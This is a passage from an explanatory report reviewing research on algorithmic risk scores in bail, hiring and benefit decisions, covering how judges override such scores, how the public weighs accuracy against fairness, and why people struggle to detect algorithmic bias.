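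Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge suffers more for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would have been harmless. The state also introduced a score for sex offenders that could be used only to authorise longer sentences, yet sentences for these offenders fell overall. The researchers suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient.

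An algorithm's advice can also give judges cover for jailing defendants. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. A defendant's freedom could therefore depend on how close the election was, even with the same judge and algorithm.

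The second fear has more support, but its importance depends on the quality of the advice. Ignoring the score was harmful in the mid-Atlantic city, probably did little harm in Virginia, and spared people unnecessary bail in Dane County. How often judges override a tool doesn't show whether they should.

Nearly all of this research concerns judges using simple scores. Judges are senior, independent and used to disagreeing with people. A benefits officer with a daily quota may find it harder to disagree with the software. A language model's recommendation, backed by persuasive written reasons, may also be harder to overrule than a number from 1 to 6.

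### What makes human review a safeguard

Many people want a human to have the final say, but in the courts studied so far, human review has mostly served to reassure them. Judges who saw an algorithm's score have rarely made measurably fewer errors than judges who didn't, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made the algorithm's choices worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which risk assessment was associated with small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the trials deserve more weight than the pooled analysis.

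Human review protects people when the reviewer knows something relevant that the algorithm doesn't, as child protection workers often do. But having more information isn't enough. The better bail judges made good use of what they knew about defendants' addictions and finances, while the weaker judges had the same information and used it badly.

The timing of the AI's advice may also matter. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports experiments in which decisions depended on whether people saw the AI's assessment before or after making their own judgement. Seeing it first can pull people towards the AI's answer, whereas it serves only as a second opinion once they have committed themselves. An official who must record a view before seeing the assessment is therefore more likely to notice the AI's mistakes, but perhaps also more likely to stick to her own mistakes.

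Whether human review helps the person being judged depends largely on whether the reviewer tends to be more lenient or harsher than the recommendation. Review was mostly good for defendants in Dane County, where judges waived nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail, and mostly bad for them in Utah. A court could let judges override the recommendation only in the defendant's favour. That would have helped many people in Utah, but it would also free some dangerous defendants whom a judge might have rightly detained. It also wouldn't guarantee equal treatment, because judges could still show mercy to White defendants more often than to Black ones.

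Courts already record the algorithm's score, the judge's decision and, for people who are released, what happened next. Courts that assign cases to judges at random could apply Angelova and colleagues' method to these records to estimate whether each judge's overrides reduce misconduct, and compare how often each judge overrides the algorithm in favour of each racial group. Defendants who ask for a human would then have some evidence about whether the judge is likely to help them.

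## Whether trust follows actual fairness

Publishing how each judge's overrides turn out would help defendants only if the figures change people's minds. In a large American experiment they did, and participants' choices depended more on the decision-maker's performance than on whether it was a human or an algorithm. Outside experiments, people rarely see such figures. They hear about prejudiced employers, read reassuring explanations or remember how their own case went, and none of these reliably shows whether an algorithm is biased.

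### Choosing by the numbers

Bansak and Paulson surveyed 9,030 American adults in mid-2022, about half of them on jailing defendants before trial and the rest on granting bank loans. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways. Because the researchers set each feature at random and independently of the others, they can estimate how much each one affects people's choices, even if people couldn't explain those choices.

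Each respondent saw ten pairs of imaginary decision-makers and chose one from each pair. Some pairs had two humans, some had two algorithms, and some had one of each. In the bail version, each decision-maker came with three figures: the percentage of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release, and the percentages of low-risk White and low-risk minority defendants wrongly held in jail. The last two are false positive rates. Respondents read that a gap between these rates raised concerns about racial discrimination, but they had to work out the gap themselves.

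The bail figures ranged from 10% to 50% and the loan figures from 0% to 10%. Applying Bansak and Paulson's estimates to each full range shows roughly how many percentage points less likely people were to choose a decision-maker with the worst figure than one with the best.

| | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or loan default rate | 44 | 43 |
| Minority false positive rate | 32 | 36 |
| White false positive rate | 24 | 26 |
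| Gap between the two false positive rates | 8 | 8 |

When people compared a human with an algorithm, a worse error rate counted against either one about equally. Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a human's. That double standard seems to weaken when people compare error rates instead of watching an algorithm make a mistake.

The penalty in the last row is added to the penalties for the errors. Suppose one algorithm wrongly jails 20% of low-risk White defendants and 40% of low-risk minority defendants, while another wrongly jails 34% of both. On these estimates, the average respondent would be about equally likely to choose either. If the two groups are the same size, the first algorithm jails 30 of every 100 low-risk defendants and the second jails 34. So people would accept some extra errors to make the error rates equal, but not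 many.

This isn't necessarily a mistake. An algorithm that wrongly jails 25% of minority defendants and 15% of White ones is better for both groups than a judge who wrongly jails 35% of each, even though the judge's error rates are equal. A minority defendant's risk of being wrongly jailed depends on the minority false positive rate, which respondents gave the second-largest weight. Nonwhite respondents and Democrats weighted it especially heavily compared with the White rate, while Republicans weighted the two equally.

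When asked directly, 26% of respondents to the bail version said that equal false positive rates were the most important goal and only 20% said that low false positive rates were, the reverse of what their choices implied. Bansak and Paulson suggest that people may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or may give the answer they think others expect. Some respondents may also not have bothered to work out the gap between the rates, but those who took longer over the survey or had a degree gave the gap no more weight.

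Public debate often covers an algorithm's bias without comparing it to the alternative's errors. In 2020, Californians voted against replacing cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after a campaign costing about $10 million portrayed the assessments as discriminatory. Bansak and Paulson's results suggest that some voters might have weighed the accusation of discrimination differently if they had also seen how often each system jailed harmless people.

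*Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* also found that support for algorithms that narrow the gaps between groups fell sharply as the loss in accuracy grew, though people cared more about equality when the gaps were large. Democrats put equality ahead of accuracy, and Republicans did the opposite. Bansak and Paulson found smaller differences between the parties, possibly because their survey didn't ask people to choose as explicitly between the two goals.

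### A public divided about the real world

When respondents chose between a judge and an algorithm, they chose the judge 7.6 percentage points more often, although the figures for the two were equally good on average. They favored bank managers over algorithms by 4.3 points. An algorithm needed a crime rate about 8 points lower to be chosen as often as a judge, and closing the racial gap, however wide, would not have been enough.

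These averages combine two opposing groups. After participants made their choices, Bansak and Paulson asked them whether human or algorithmic decision-makers do better in the real world at keeping crime or defaults low and at treating racial groups equally.

| | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Believe algorithms do better at both | 33% | 38% |
| How often they chose the algorithm | 56% | 54% |
| Believe humans do better at both | 40% | 30% |
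| How often they chose the human | 63% | 59% |

Jacovi and colleagues proposed testing whether trust is warranted by making a system better or worse and seeing whether trust changes. Bansak and Paulson did something similar with imaginary systems, and the results are partly encouraging, because people's choices shifted towards the systems that performed better. Even people who lean towards judges or algorithms will often pick the other if it performs much better.

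People's general beliefs still affected their choices even when they saw specific figures. They may have doubted the figures, or cared about something the survey left out, such as the chance to be heard. Some may also have adjusted their stated beliefs to match the choices they had just made.

Those beliefs were about judges and algorithms in general, but which does better varies from court to court. For people to rely on evidence about a particular court instead, someone would first have to produce the figures and persuade people to believe them.

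### When human prejudice makes a biased algorithm look better

In the hospital experiments described earlier, a reminder of racial inequality moved Black participants towards an algorithm, but the reminder did not mention algorithms' own failings. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) covered both. All 716 American participants read about a hiring algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than similarly qualified White ones. About half first read that employers have long discriminated against Black applicants and still do.

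The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| | Did not read about employers | Read about employers |
|---|---|---|
| White participants: fairness of the scores | −1.32 | −1.59 |
| Other participants: fairness of the scores | −1.56 | −1.17 |
| White participants: trust in the algorithm | −1.27 | −1.55 |
| Other participants: trust in the algorithm | −1.48 | −1.29 |

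Reading about discrimination by employers made White participants more negative about the algorithm and other participants more positive, though both groups still considered it unfair. The algorithm was equally biased whether or not participants had read about discrimination, so the change in trust can't reflect a change in its quality.

Lima and colleagues suggest that stressing human bias may make algorithms look more objective by comparison. If so, participants were comparing algorithms with humans without being asked to. It can be reasonable to prefer a biased algorithm to a more biased employer, but participants had no figures showing which was more biased.

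The clearest finding is that trust moved in opposite directions in the two groups. The rise among participants who were not White could be due to chance, and the paper's margins of error imply that the fall among White participants was only borderline significant on most measures. Only 127 of the 344 participants who were not White were Black, and the algorithm discriminated only against Black applicants, although a finer breakdown by race gave consistent results.

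Lima and colleagues also told some participants that the algorithm learned from past human decisions, and warned others that it could repeat the biases in those decisions. These explanations improved people's understanding but had almost no effect on their ratings overall. The warning did lower trust among White participants, but apparently not among the group with more reason to worry about bias.

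### Less anger at the same discrimination

People are also less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because its application screener gave women lower ratings. For some participants the screener was a human resources specialist, and for others it was an algorithm. Outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the screener was the specialist and 61 when it was the algorithm.

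The difference was not significant among the first 240 people, so the researchers announced a plan to recruit more and ended up with 770. Five further studies, covering race and age as well as sex, found the same pattern. The pattern was weakest in the largest of these five studies, which had 1,503 British participants.

Participants saw the algorithm as less prejudiced, which statistically explained their weaker outrage. Their reaction is partly reasonable, but an applicant rejected by the algorithm still loses the job. Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm. If employers look for bias because of complaints and lawsuits, a biased algorithm could stay in place longer than a biased recruiter.

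People also give algorithms less credit for being fair. When a company reduced gender inequality, its reputation improved less if an algorithm was responsible than if employees were. News about an algorithm's fairness, good or bad, may therefore affect the company's reputation less than it should.

People may not always see algorithms as less prejudiced than humans. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, in which people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. This is a conference poster, and there is more evidence for weaker outrage at algorithmic discrimination. Because Bigman worked on both projects, the conflicting results are probably due to a difference between the scenarios that nobody has yet identified.

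Whether people recognise bias also depends on whose decisions they are examining. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024), participants made decisions and then judged how biased those decisions were. They saw more bias in an algorithm trained on their decisions than in the decisions themselves, even when the algorithm's decisions were identical to theirs. According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, the effect held even among women and Black participants, and when accurate judgements earned a cash bonus.

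Participants saw as much bias in other people's decisions as in the algorithms' decisions, so the finding doesn't show that people hold algorithms to a higher standard than other humans. They saw less bias only in their own decisions, which makes the finding matter more for a judge than for a defendant. A judge who believes she is impartial might recognise the bias in her own decisions if a court showed them to her as the output of an algorithm. Celiktutan and colleagues found that people were also more willing to correct biased decisions when they thought an algorithm had made them.

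### Explanations, and gaps that look natural

Explanations can increase trust in a biased model without making its bias more apparent. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a study in which about 80 people made predictions with help from a model that relied heavily on race and family income. Those who received the most explanatory material gave the model an average trust rating of 25.3, compared with 16.8 among those who received the least. The share who called the model fair was also highest in the two groups with the most material, although average ratings of its bias did not differ significantly between groups. Only three participants even partly understood which facts mattered most to its predictions.

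Explanations raised trust without changing the model, as did the attractive interface Jacovi and colleagues describe. An institution could therefore use explanations to win trust for a discriminatory model.

Even people who can see a difference between groups may consider it natural, as in the cancer-prediction survey by Tong and colleagues. In a typical question, a model trained only on one racial group, Race A, was 88% accurate and a model trained only on another, Race B, was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three versions of a combined system:

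| | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Both groups at the average | 83% | 83% |
| The original difference kept | 88% | 78% |

Participants tended to prefer the last version, which is surprising because the first version is just as good for Race A and much better for Race B. Their preference for the last version over the first was often not statistically significant, but they still did not see the first as fairer. Tong and colleagues think people treated the original accuracies as a reference point and judged the other versions by how far they departed from it.

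The participants considered why accuracy differed between the races. When Race A had higher accuracy and more training data, they showed no clear preference for keeping the difference, presumably because collecting more data on Race B might have removed it. When Race A had lower accuracy despite more data, they usually preferred to keep the difference, since it seemed to come from the difficulty of the task.

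The researchers wanted to study how people judge fairness when groups have different base rates, such as different rates of cancer. They thought base rates would confuse people, so they used accuracy instead. The two are related but not the same, and a result about diagnosing cancer may not apply to jailing people. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 85 remained after the others gave up or failed checks on their answers.

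Still, the result suggests how a biased risk score could seem fair. Someone who treats arrest records as an accurate measure of crime, even where policing is uneven, may accept one group's higher rate of false alarms as unavoidable. People can reason sensibly about the cause of a gap only if someone tells them the cause.

### Why experience teaches so little

New York's bail figures show how weak one person's case is as evidence of bias. Suppose a Black defendant who would stay out of trouble if released suspects that his judge is biased. He thinks the judge is equally likely to give him an 82% chance of release, which is the city's average for such Black defendants in Arnold and colleagues' figures, or the 86% chance a White defendant would have.

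If the judge jails him, he should think the biased possibility 56% likely, because his risk of jail was 18% under that possibility and 14% under the other. If the judge releases him, the figure falls only to 49%, so he learns almost nothing either way. A researcher would need about 1,300 harmless defendants of each race to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small by the usual statistical standard, and would also face the selective labels problem.

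Job applicants have more decisions to learn from, but they learn less from each one. If a Black-sounding name lowers the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, as in the experiment Keita and colleagues cite, someone who sends 100 applications would lose about two replies and could not tell which two, because most employers who don't reply give no reason. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) surveyed 100 students, and only 17% were confident that they had never experienced bias from AI.

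People hear about more cases by talking to friends and neighbours, but those cases only show disparity. Residents can see if the courts jail many people from their neighbourhood, but not how the courts treat equally risky people elsewhere, or what an algorithm would have decided in the same cases. They are also more likely to hear about an outrageous decision than an ordinary one.

People may also mistake a good result for a fair process, even though a prejudiced decision can turn out well. *Artificial fairness?*, an experiment on police decisions, found that participants trusted a decision more and considered it less biased when it turned out well, whether an officer or an algorithm had made it.

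People may not notice an algorithm's bias even after working with it repeatedly. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a biased algorithm made people's judgements more biased by as much as an accurate one made them more accurate, yet people reported that the biased algorithm had influenced them less. A caseworker who uses a biased score every day could therefore sincerely say that it hardly affects her, and a claimant who meets her once has even less evidence for judging whether the score is biased.

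### Preferences and evidence for three groups

The last column of the table compares each group's preference with the audits. It does not show whether evidence would change those preferences, because none of these preference studies showed participants an audit and then asked them again.

| Group | Known preference | What audits show | Is the trust warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | Fine and colleagues: Black participants gave judges who used no AI the highest fairness ratings | Ben-Michael and colleagues: following the PSA in Dane County would have meant more unnecessary bail, especially for non-White arrestees. Kleinberg and colleagues: an algorithm for New York could outperform judges and reduce racial disparities | Trust in the judge is warranted in Dane County, but would be unwarranted in New York if the city offered that algorithm |
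| Women seeking jobs | Pethig and Kroenung: 66% of unemployed women chose an algorithm over a male evaluator, and 39% over a female one | Gao and colleagues: GPT-3.5 favoured men, but none of 13 later models did. Keita and colleagues: five older models estimated higher salaries for men | Untested, because neither audit compared the models with male recruiters |
| Benefit claimants of foreign origin | No direct evidence. Dong and colleagues: claimants in general were less willing than others to let AI decide | Lighthouse Reports: Amsterdam's original model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and its caseworkers against Dutch ones. DWP: its model was about 2.3 times as likely to wrongly flag non-UK nationals as UK nationals | Untested, though preferring caseworkers to Amsterdam's original model would fit the evidence |

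The preferences in the top row come from the general public, not from defendants.

Amsterdam's figures could help fill the gap in the bottom row, because the model's bias changed direction between versions. Researchers could show foreign-born claimants the results for the caseworkers and the original model, and ask which they would prefer. They could then repeat the question with the results of the live pilot, in which the corrected model was biased against Dutch applicants instead. Claimants whose trust follows the evidence should become more willing to accept the model, while those who simply dislike machines or distrust officials would give the same answer both times.
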